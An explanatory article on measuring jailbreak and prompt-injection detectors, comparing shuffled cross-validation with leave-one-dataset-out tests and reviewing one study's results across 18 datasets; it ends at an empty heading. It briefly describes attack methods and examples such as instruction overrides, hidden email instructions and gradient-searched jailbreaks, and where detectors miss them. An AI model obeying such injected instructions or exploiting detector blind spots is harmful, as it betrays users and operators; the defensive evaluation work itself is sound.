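# Cross-validation of jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors, and how far its results carry over to new attacks

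## What a detector does and what cross-validation measures

A jailbreak or prompt-injection detector is a model or rule that scores the input of a large language model as attack or benign. Companies run these detectors, also called guard classifiers or guardrails, in front of chatbots and of agents that read email, search the web or operate software. The usual way to measure a detector is to collect known attacks and ordinary prompts, train it on part of the collection and test it on the rest. K-fold cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time, so that every prompt serves once as a test case. Detectors often get nearly perfect scores. But every kind of attack in the test part has usually appeared in the training part too, and attackers keep finding new kinds. Studies of how far the scores carry over to new kinds of attack have found anything from almost no loss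 to a detector that missed every attack in an unfamiliar dataset.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack families

A *jailbreak* is a prompt built to make a model give output that its safety training would refuse, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as a scene in a play. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that diverts a model from its assigned task. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, perhaps telling a customer-service bot to ignore its developer's orders and print them out. In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives inside a document, email or tool output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a third party writes this kind of instruction and the user is often the victim. Injections work because trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel.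 *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, describes how one line in a hostile attachment can make an assistant with access to a user's email write and send messages for the attacker.

Usage varies, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a well-known list of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Keeping the terms separate is useful when discussing detectors because the two kinds of attack can differ considerably in their text. A jailbreak is generally a request for something forbidden, while an injected instruction ("forward the last invoice to this address") may be harmless in itself and count as an attack only because of where it appears.

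An *attack family* is the set of all attack prompts made by one method or template. For example, GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites a request until the target complies, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. NIST also lists manual techniques such as role-play, demands that the answer begin with an affirmative phrase, and encodings like base64. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice. Base64 and the ROT13 cipher could count as two families or as one family of encodings, and any claim about "new families" depends on that choice.

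### How a detector arrives at a verdict

A fine-tuned text classifier starts as a small pretrained language model. Its developer trains it further on prompts labelled as attacks or benign, so that it learns to estimate the probability that a prompt is an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's detector work this way.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran each prompt through the open model Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the 4,096 activations of its final layer at the last token of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Such a probe trains in minutes, but it requires access to the model's internals, and companies that sell models through an interface do not usually provide that access.

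A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. The developer prompts it to classify the input as an attack or not, and uses its answer as the verdict. This requires no labelled training set, although the model's pretraining data may well include published attacks.

### True positives, false positives and the threshold

Suppose that 100 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs pass through a detector, with this result:

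| | Flagged as attack | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR, or recall) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 99%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 1%. Half of the alarms are still false, because there are a hundred benign inputs for every attack. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use the same ratio in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* to warn against interpreting a low FPR without considering how rare attacks are. Some studies instead report F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. F1 depends on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs in the test set. It is 0.66 for the table above and would be 0.99 for the same detector on 100 attacks and 100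 benign inputs.

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The threshold and the resulting TPR and FPR are the detector's *operating point*. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *AUROC* measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect ranking. However, AUROC includes thresholds nobody would use, and it can hide large differences at the low FPRs that matter in practice. Arp and colleagues compared two detectors of vulnerable source code. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.984 and a simple linear classifier 0.986, but at an FPR of 2.9% the network caught 81.8% of the vulnerable snippets and the linear classifier 96.3%.

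A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so each wording of its instructions gives a single operating point. These points can differ widely. Fomin tested four wordings with the same model and measured TPRs on indirect injections from 11% (at an FPR of 1.4%) to 93% (at an FPR of 18.9%).

### Cross-validation step by step

Suppose a collection has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and k is 5. The evaluator shuffles the prompts and divides them into five folds of 400, usually *stratified* so that each fold keeps the overall ratio of attacks to benign prompts. A detector trains on folds 2 to 5 and scores every prompt in fold 1. A new detector then trains on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores fold 2, and so on until each fold has been the test fold once. Every prompt then has a score from a detector that did not train on it, and the evaluator computes the TPR, FPR and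 AUROC from those scores. The evaluator should also choose the threshold without using the test fold. Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of each training set for this.

All this guards against memorisation of individual prompts. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states this assumption in its definition of ordinary supervised learning, where the aim is a low expected error under that distribution. If future inputs come from the same distribution, the average error over the five folds is a good estimate of future error, though slightly pessimistic because each detector trained on only four fifths of the data.

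Close agreement between folds is limited evidence of what a detector has learned. Goehausen and Sousa ran five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks and found F1 between 98.48% and 98.68% in every fold. They describe such tight clustering as a leak-free signal. But shuffled folds contain the same sources in about the same proportions, so the scores would agree just as closely if the detector had only learned to recognise the sources.

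### Two errors to estimate

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from their training data, treat a data distribution as a weighted mixture of domains such as hospitals or cameras. The same notation suits attack families. Let family $f$ have a distribution $P_f$ over prompts and a weight $q_f$, its share of the attacks in the collection. Let $\ell(h(x))$ be 1 if detector $h$ misses attack $x$ and 0 if it flags it. The expected error on a new prompt from the same mixture of families is

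$$R_{\text{same}}(h)=\sum_{f=1}^{F} q_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_f}\big[\ell(h(x))\big]$$

and the expected error on a prompt from a new family $g$ is

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim M}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x))\big],\qquad g\notin\{1,\dots,F\}$$

where $M$ is a distribution over families that attackers might use. Subtracting either error from 1 gives the corresponding TPR. Benign inputs have an analogous pair, with false alarms as the errors, because a new customer brings unfamiliar harmless text as surely as an unfamiliar attacker brings new attacks.

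Shuffled cross-validation estimates $R_{\text{same}}$. More prompts from the $F$ collected families make that estimate more precise but don't help estimate $R_{\text{new}}$, because the formula for $R_{\text{new}}$ doesn't include those families' distributions. A change in the proportions of known families, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, is a milder problem because an evaluator can compute the TPR for each family and reweight the results. Reweighting can't account for a family that has no prompts in the collection.

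The weak point of $R_{\text{new}}$ is its assumption of a fixed $M$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that leaving out one domain at a time assumes that training and test domains are drawn from a common "meta-distribution". This is plausible for hospitals, but a fixed $M$ is at best a rough model for attack families, because attackers choose their methods, sometimes in response to the detector they face.

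### A worked example with ten families

In a hypothetical example, there are ten attack families of 100 prompts each. Each family has a template marker, such as a fixed opening phrase, that appears in all of its prompts and nowhere else. A detector learns the markers in its training data. It also learns a general signal from what attacks have in common, and that signal catches 60% of the prompts in a family absent from training. Its FPR is the same throughout.

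In five-fold cross-validation, each training set contains about 80 prompts from every family, so the detector learns all ten markers before it is tested. It flags all 1,000 attacks over the five rounds, for a TPR of 100%. When one family is left out at a time, the detector trains on the other nine and never learns the marker of the family it is tested on. It can use only the general signal, so it flags 60 of the 100 prompts, and its average TPR over ten rounds is 60%. Both results are correct, because the first applies to attacks from known families ($R_{\text{same}}$ is 0) and the second to attacks from new ones ($R_{\text{new}}$ is 0.4). If a quarter of next year's attacks came from new families, the detector would catch 90% of all attacks.

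The five-fold score can also rank detectors in the wrong order for new attacks. Suppose a second detector ignores the markers but has a better general signal, which catches 80% of attacks from any family. It scores 80% in cross-validation, below the marker-learner's 100%, even though the marker-learner catches only 60% of attacks from new families. A developer who tunes a detector by its five-fold score will keep choosing markers, and improving the marker-learner's general signal will not raise the score, which is already 100%.

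Shuffling the data more thoroughly does not help, because shuffling is meant to make the folds alike. A family is new to the detector tested on it only if all its prompts land in the same fold. If each prompt goes to one of five folds independently, the chance of this for a family of ten prompts is $5\times(1/5)^{10}=5^{-9}$, about one in two million. For a family of 100 prompts, as in the example, it is $5^{-99}$. Repeating cross-validation with new random seeds only averages over splits with the same overlap between training and test families.

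The 60% figure is also uncertain because it is based on a small number of families. If TPR varied between families with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over ten families would have a standard error of roughly 9.5 points, and collecting ten thousand prompts per family would barely reduce it. The effective sample size for $R_{\text{new}}$ is therefore closer to the number of families than to the number of prompts.

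### Leaving out whole groups

*Grouped folds* remedy this by giving every prompt a group label and putting all prompts with the same label in the same fold. The label can stand for a cluster of near-copies, a source or an attack method, and this choice determines what counts as "unseen".

*Leave-one-dataset-out* (LODO) treats each source dataset as a separate group. The evaluator trains on all datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with 18 datasets and measured an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 in shuffled five-fold cross-validation. A test dataset that contains only attacks gives a TPR but no FPR, and one that contains only benign prompts gives just an FPR. An AUROC across all the datasets therefore has to pool scores from detectors trained on different data.

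*Leave-one-family-out* is the same procedure with attack families in place of datasets. The held-out family has to be excluded from score recalibration and the choice of every threshold, as well as from training. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on web servers, does this by using only benign traffic and the other families for all three steps. It also splits the remaining attacks in one of its datasets by payload, so that no payload appears on both sides of the split. Even with these precautions, the pretraining data of a model used as a detector may include the held-out family, and the model's provider does not fully document that data.

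Leave-one-domain-out testing comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies classifiers that must work on sources absent from their training data. The usual references are Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and the WILDS benchmark, and *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) calls leave-one-domain-out testing the field's usual protocol. Security researchers had warned of the underlying problem before anyone was building prompt-injection detectors. Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that finding network attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning does well. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that in 90% of them the data failed, at least in part, to represent the real problem properly.

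### Near-duplicates across folds

A score from shuffled cross-validation can exceed performance on new attacks for several reasons, which need different fixes. The simplest is that attack collections contain many prompts that differ by only a few words. If one is in the training data and another is in the test fold, the detector only has to recognise a near-copy. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) sorted a corpus of 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups by textual overlap, linking any two prompts whose sets of text fragments had a Jaccard similarity (shared fragments divided by all fragments) of at least 0.8.

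Copies can be less obvious than that. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) deals with classifiers that judge whether a model's response is harmful. Sixteen models answered every question in its corpus, so the same question could appear sixteen times, and attack techniques added further copies. If the rows were split at random, a classifier could learn the question and ignore the response. The study therefore put all rows with the same question into one partition. Probes have a similar problem. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), short or templated responses produced activation vectors that were identical to the last bit, so a probe could score well by matching a test vector to its duplicate in the training data. Grouping the duplicates prevented this.

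One can measure the effect by running shuffled and grouped folds side by side. Goehausen and Sousa define it as

$$\Delta F_1=F_1^{\text{stratified}}-F_1^{\text{grouped}}$$

with near-duplicates, and pieces of the same long prompt, sharing a group. They add that the difference is uninformative when the data contain neither. Sometimes it comes out close to zero for a good reason. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in the reasoning of five language models, then regrouped the folds so that all variants of a base problem stayed together. AUROC changed by no more than 0.003, and for three of the models it went up slightly. The same probes kept an AUROC above 0.91 on types of error left out of training.

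A small $\Delta F_1$ rules out little besides copying. If the prompts within each family in the ten-family example shared only their marker, grouping near-duplicates would not change any fold, and the score would stay at 100%.

### Dataset shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable link to whether a prompt is an attack. Shortcuts arise easily when attacks and benign prompts come from different sources. As Fomin points out, if one dataset holds only attacks and another only office email, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. The shortcut could be the formatting, the typical length or a stock phrase. It works in every shuffled fold because every fold contains examples from every dataset.

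Arp and colleagues constructed an example of this with Android apps. They first combined benign apps from Google's store with malware from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malware with samples from Google's store. The TPR of one published detector fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, and that of another from 88.3% to 73.4%. The first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps far outnumbered malware. The web address of Google's store was among that detector's five strongest signs of a benign app.

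Their second case is closer to the example's template markers. Programs that identify the author of code had done well on entries to a programming contest, where contestants paste in personal templates and leave much of that code unused. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy dropped by 48%. After retraining on files without the unused code, it was only 6 to 7% below the original. The programs could therefore learn real style, but had relied on the templates because they were easier to learn. A detector that relies on a strong shortcut may also have a usable general signal, but a shuffled score can't show whether it does.

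LODO exposes shortcuts of this kind if the datasets are separate. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of the prompts in the collection were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one dataset is left out, its duplicates in the others remain in training, so LODO probably slightly overstates performance on benign prompts.

### Families seen in training

Even with the copies and shortcuts removed, a shuffled score would still come from detectors that had trained on every attack family in the test. The experiment is still valid for measuring how well detectors recognise known attacks, which is useful because attackers reuse published methods. $R_{\text{same}}$ is the right figure for that purpose. The score is inflated when someone reads it as $1-R_{\text{new}}$.

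A single attack family can span several datasets, so LODO does not fully answer the question about families. Fomin's collection includes AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of directly harmful requests that lie close together in the model's activations. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when each dataset was left out separately, with the other still in training, and 44.6% when the whole category was left out.

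The loss can also be negligible. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard on attempts to extract a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard flagged 99.9% of one family and 100% of the other three, with no false positives. All four families pursue the same narrow goal, so they may have much in common. The benign prompts were also split at random into training and test sets, so only the attacks were of a new kind. A detector that learned to recognise that benign set and flagged everything else could have achieved the same result.

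## Eighteen datasets, each left out in turn

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Fomin of the security company Zenity, examines the difference between shuffled and leave-one-dataset-out scores. Its results show clearly that a detector does worse on datasets absent from its training. It is much less certain that dataset shortcuts cause the loss, because removing the shortcuts Fomin identified barely changed the scores.

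### The collection and the probe

The collection has about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are attacks. Mosscap and Gandalf both consist of attempts to make a model reveal a password under the same system prompt. Fomin therefore merged Gandalf's 114 prompts into Mosscap for LODO, which left 17 datasets. Six of these contain only attacks, and five contain only benign prompts. The other six contain both, although BIPIA and WildJailbreak have few benign prompts.

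The main detector is the logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which flags any prompt with a score above 0.5. The table shows its accuracy on each dataset under LODO. For the six datasets with an official test split, the table also shows accuracy on that split when the rest of the dataset was included in the training data. On an attack-only dataset, accuracy is the TPR, and on a benign-only dataset it is 1 minus the FPR.

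| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| Deepset | instruction overrides, political bias | 546 | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks, instruction hijacking | 10,000 | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play | 5,000 | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
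| SafeGuard | context manipulation | 8,236 | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | instructions in tool output | 1,054 | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| LLMail | instructions in email bodies | 9,998 | 100% | – | 71.4% |
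| Mosscap and Gandalf | password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| 10k Prompts | varied requests | 9,924 | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| Dolly | instructions | 10,000 | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| Enron | office email | 10,000 | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| OpenOrca | instructions | 9,997 | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 0% | – | 95.1% |

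### One probe, three scores

AUROC fell from 0.996 in shuffled cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO, so the chance that a random benign prompt scored higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the 48,904 prompts in the official test splits. Those prompts came from six of the training datasets, more than half of them from Mosscap alone, so they did not test the probe on new datasets, although evaluators often regard a separate test set as stricter than cross-validation.

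Fomin repeated the comparison with four language models and found gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin used LODO scores to choose the layer for each model, so the left-out datasets had some influence on the design of the probes. This tends to raise LODO accuracy, so the true gaps may be slightly larger. Replacing the 8B model with Llama-3.1-70B raised average LODO accuracy (weighted by dataset size) only slightly, from 81.8% to 82.5% at the final layer and 83.0% at an earlier one.

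The 95% confidence interval for the LODO figure is only 0.911 to 0.915, but it reflects the number of prompts, not the number of datasets. On the six attack-only datasets, the TPR ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. The unweighted average is 73.2%, with a standard error of about 9 points if the six are treated as a sample of the attack datasets a detector might encounter. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of a substantial loss than of its exact size.

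### Where the losses fall

Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (SafeGuard) and 25.4 points (Jayavibhav). Deepset's 2.5-point drop could easily be noise, because its test split has only 116 prompts and the standard error there is 3.7 points. The probe also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar benign text. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when Enron was in training and 17.4% when it was left out.

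For the datasets without a test split, a low LODO result does not by itself show that leaving the dataset out hurt performance, since a dataset can be hard even for a detector that trained on part of it. Goehausen and Sousa also ran LODO, on their 16 benchmarks, and their detector did much worse on ILION-bench than on the rest. Its F1 on ILION-bench was also low in their shuffled cross-validation, at 74.6% against 97.4% for the whole collection at the same threshold. They attribute the poor LODO result to ILION-bench's unusual role-play structure, but the dataset was hard for the detector even when it was not left out. The same may be true of HarmBench, which could explain its 42.8% in the table.

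Results for single datasets also depend heavily on details of the probe. Accuracy on BIPIA fell from 63.1% to 7.4% when the probe read layer 19 of the model instead of layer 31. Reading the last token of the formatted prompt, instead of the last token of the user's message, reduced accuracy on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1% but raised it on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%. The 98.9% result on InjecAgent did not carry over to the 70B model, where probes caught 64.8% of the attacks at the final layer and 28.7% at the earlier one. A high LODO score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that probes in general can detect that kind of attack.

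### Looking for shortcuts

The losses may arise because the probe partly recognises datasets instead of attacks. In Mosscap, for example, each prompt comes with a system message that tells the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". The developer wrote this message, not the attacker, but in this collection it always accompanies an attack, so the probe could easily learn to treat it as a sign of one.

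Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder* to find such features. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, which makes it easier to interpret than a raw activation. Fomin's autoencoder takes its input from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and has 131,072 features, of which an average of 47 are active on each token.

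A logistic regression on these features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. The features therefore contain the information a detector would need to take shortcuts. This does not show that the detector takes them, because almost any text classifier could tell office email from password requests by subject matter.

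*Coefficient retention* is a measure of how far the detector's weights depend on particular datasets. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a detector trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The retention of the feature is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector. Its weight is 1.9 after training without Enron, 2.1 without LLMail and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. Fomin classes a feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut. If the weight without Mosscap had been −0.4, the retention would be −0.2, and the feature would have changed from evidence of an attack to evidence of a benign prompt. A feature whose weight never fell below 1.6 would have a retention of at least 0.8 and count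 as stable.

Of the top 50 features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) fell below the cutoff of 0.5. A parallel analysis in the latest version of the paper gave 44%. These shares depend strongly on the settings. For the 50 Llama-3.1-8B features, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. At a cutoff of 0.5, it is 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts, including a feature that responds to Enron's email signatures, only weakly distinguish attacks from benign prompts. The other six are active at least one and a half times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so they look useful until a particular dataset is left out. One of these six keeps only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

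Low retention can also have more innocent causes. Because the formula takes the minimum, a feature counts as a shortcut if its weight changes a lot when any one dataset is removed. Mosscap is the only dataset in the collection devoted to password extraction, so a feature that really detected such attempts would lose weight without it. Mosscap is also linked to six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and some of these may be genuine signals that the detector can learn only from Mosscap. Weight can also move between two features that respond to the same prompts without changing what the detector recognises.

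### Removing the shortcuts

If these features caused the gap, a detector without them should do better on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin set the 14 shortcut features to zero and repeated LODO. The average AUROC within the six mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, though Deepset gained 2.8 points and Jayavibhav lost 2.4.

This result has at least two possible explanations. Other features may carry the same information about datasets, so removing 14 of 131,072 leaves plenty of substitutes. Or the left-out datasets may contain attacks that the detector can't recognise with or without shortcuts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, so Fomin presents the analysis as a diagnosis of which features depend on particular datasets, not as an explanation of the gap. The diagnosis also covers only the weaker probe, the one on autoencoder features, which had a pooled LODO AUROC of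 0.838. The headline result of 0.912 came from the probe on raw activations, which has no comparable list of shortcuts.

Retention does help explain individual verdicts. A common way to explain a linear detector's verdict is to rank features by activation times weight. Multiplying this score by retention moves features that depend on one dataset down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The new ranking may give a security analyst a more credible explanation, but it doesn't change the verdict.

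Fomin tried seven fixes for the gap and still calls reducing it systematically an open challenge. The methods from domain-generalisation research had mixed effects. *Group DRO* trains a classifier to reduce its loss on whichever group it currently handles worst, instead of its average loss. *DANN* trains an internal representation from which a second classifier can't identify an input's source. Accuracy on BIPIA rose by 13 points in one case, but accuracy on Mosscap fell by 9, and the results varied between random seeds.

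Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, so DANN's training, which hides the dataset, will tend to hide the label as well. Adding more benign prompts in the style of each attack dataset would probably help more than another training method, because the system message or email format would then stop predicting the label.

### Comparison with released detectors

Fomin also ran several existing detectors on the collection, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard classifies conversations as safe or unsafe by their content. A third detector was Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. Because the detectors' FPRs differ, the fairest comparison adjusts the probe's threshold to match each detector's FPR on the benign-only datasets, which Fomin did. The table gives the TPR for each category of attack, with the probe always under LODO.

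| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool output | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | – | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | – | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
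| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

According to the paper's list of contributions, the probes substantially outperform these detectors, which is true of indirect injections at an FPR of 3.0% or 4.4%. At 0.4%, however, Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3% of them and the probe only 20.5%, and Prompt Guard 2 is also well ahead on jailbreaks and password extraction. Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms its user can accept, and a company with heavy benign traffic might well need the lower rate.

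Two of the most striking figures in the table are hard to interpret. Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may come from the "LIGHTHOUSE" system message, which Fomin passed to the detector together with the attack. A detector that reacted to that message alone would flag every prompt in Mosscap.

The probe's 94.5% on tool output has a similar weakness. None of the five benign datasets consists of tool output, so a probe that flagged anything in that format would do just as well. The judge uses the same model but catches only 21.5% of these attacks, so Fomin suggests that a model's activations contain safety signals that prompting fails to bring out. This may be right, but the probe could also be reacting to the format, and the data can't rule that out without harmless tool output. The Meta detectors could not be included in this test because they don't accept tool messages.

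The study also covers detectors from ProtectAI and Deepset. Released detectors may have an advantage over the probe, because their makers could have trained them on some of the same public data, and Deepset published one of the 17 datasets. The probe is not completely free of this problem, because Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that modern models were pretrained on Deepset's dataset, SafeGuard and BIPIA.

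### Pooling scores from seventeen detectors

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of released detectors, cites LODO work as part of the case that standard splits overstate detector quality. The 8.4-point gap between the standard-split and LODO AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B supports this only if the two AUROCs measure the same thing, and they may not. Because eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, the LODO figure pools scores from differently trained detectors. For instance, it compares a Mosscap attack's score from a detector trained without Mosscap to an Enron email's score from a detector trained without Enron. Forman and Scholz warned in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that papers and software packages compute AUROC across folds in incompatible ways.

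Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe a bias from pooling. Leaving an attack out of the training data slightly lowers the share of attacks, so many models give somewhat lower scores to everything, including the left-out attack. Leaving out a benign example has the opposite effect. In their tests on random data, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation.

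In their simulations the bias shrank as the test folds grew, because a large random fold has nearly the same mix of labels as the rest of the data. A single-class dataset never has that mix, however large it is. Without Mosscap, attacks make up about 41% of the training data, and without Enron about 52%. In a logistic regression this difference alone would shift scores by roughly 0.43 in log-odds, enough to lower a score of 0.60 to just under 0.50. This lowers the scores of Mosscap attacks relative to those of Enron emails, so the pooled LODO figure probably understates how well the detectors rank prompts. Stratified five-fold cross-validation has almost none of this bias.

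The effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Austin and colleagues corrected it by dropping training examples of the opposite label, so every training set had the same mix of labels. Models that already separated the classes well hardly changed, and four published biomedical analyses gained between 0.005 and 0.021. Running LODO with the same share of attacks in all 17 training sets would show how much the effect matters here.

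One detector produces all the scores for each mixed dataset, so the AUROC within a dataset doesn't pool scores from different detectors. These AUROCs range from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. On BIPIA, the detector ranks an attack above a benign prompt only about two times in three, and differences between detectors can't explain that result.

There is also a case for pooling. *On Averaging ROC Curves* argues that an aggregate curve should represent performance as the classifiers will be deployed. If a company sets a threshold once and applies it to unfamiliar traffic, poor ranking and shifts in the scale of the scores both hurt its results, and pooled AUROC is sensitive to both. A company that can adjust the threshold on its own traffic should do better than the pooled figure suggests.

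### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

The accuracy gaps might also partly reflect the 0.5 threshold, since a detector can rank the prompts of an unfamiliar dataset correctly and still have poor accuracy if most of its scores fall on one side of 0.5. The best thresholds for F1 vary widely, from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. For all the data together, the best threshold is 0.01, which raises F1 from 0.793 to 0.848.

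The choice of threshold explains little of the largest gap in the table, the 25.4-point loss on Jayavibhav. Moving from 0.5 to the best threshold improves F1 there by less than one point, so most of the loss must come from worse ranking. The best threshold adds 8 points of F1 on Deepset and 17 on BIPIA.

BIPIA's best threshold has little to do with calibration, though. Because 95% of its prompts are attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.976, so maximising F1 favours a very low threshold however well the detector ranks prompts. The within-dataset AUROC is more informative, and for BIPIA it is poor. Calibration is a real problem under LODO, but detectors also rank prompts less well.

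### Are single-class datasets to blame?

Fomin reports a gap of 12.5 points on five mixed datasets. This responds to another possible objection, that the collection exaggerates the problem because a developer with fewer single-class datasets might never face such strong shortcuts.

The details of this reply don't quite fit the rest of the paper. It gives BIPIA's gap as 41.1 points, but the main probe's accuracy on BIPIA under LODO was 63.1%, so its in-domain accuracy would have to be 104.2%. The gap can't be in the main probe's AUROC either, since 0.655 plus 0.411 is more than 1. The figure must come from some other probe or training set. BIPIA also has a large influence on the result. If 12.5 is a plain average over the five datasets, the other four average only about 5.4 points. BIPIA is barely a mixed dataset, since 95% of it is attacks.

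In the main table, four mixed datasets have official test splits, and attacks make up between 30% and 50% of each. Their gaps are 25.4, 18.0, 2.5 and 1.2 points, an average of 11.8. Losses therefore also occur on reasonably balanced datasets, although two of the four show almost no loss. The cause of the losses remains unclear, because the detectors still trained on all eleven single-class datasets and could have learned shortcuts from them. Training and testing only on balanced datasets would be a more direct test.

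### New categories and different definitions of an attack

The test on AdvBench and HarmBench showed that a related dataset in training can make harmful requests much easier to detect. Accuracy was 26.5 points lower when Fomin left out the whole category. Mosscap has no closely related dataset once Gandalf is part of it, so its LODO result is already something like a test on a new category. A LODO average therefore combines results from quite different degrees of novelty. Categories can also be hard to isolate. Removing only the datasets listed as jailbreak collections would still leave jailbreaks from Jayavibhav and Qualifire in training.

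The result for harmful requests may partly reflect a disagreement about labels. A plain request for help with a crime uses no trick to get past a model's safety training, and it doesn't divert the model from an assigned task. A detector trained only on disguised jailbreaks and injections could reasonably let it through, but that counts as a miss on AdvBench and HarmBench. Among the released detectors, LlamaGuard catches 97.4% of harmful requests and 15.2% of password extraction, while Prompt Guard 2 catches 36.7% of harmful requests and 100% of password extraction. They differ at least partly because Meta designed them to find different things.

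Goehausen and Sousa also complain that definitions of a positive label are inconsistent, and they search their benchmarks for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels. The exact duplicates in Fomin's collection are all benign, so their labels do not conflict. However, the datasets' labelling rules differ even where no prompt appears twice. Neither a different threshold nor a better way of computing AUROC can correct for that. Annotators would have to label a sample from every dataset by one definition, and the LODO scores on those labels would then show how much of the loss comes from failing to recognise attacks.

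## Probes that learned wording or one kind of attack

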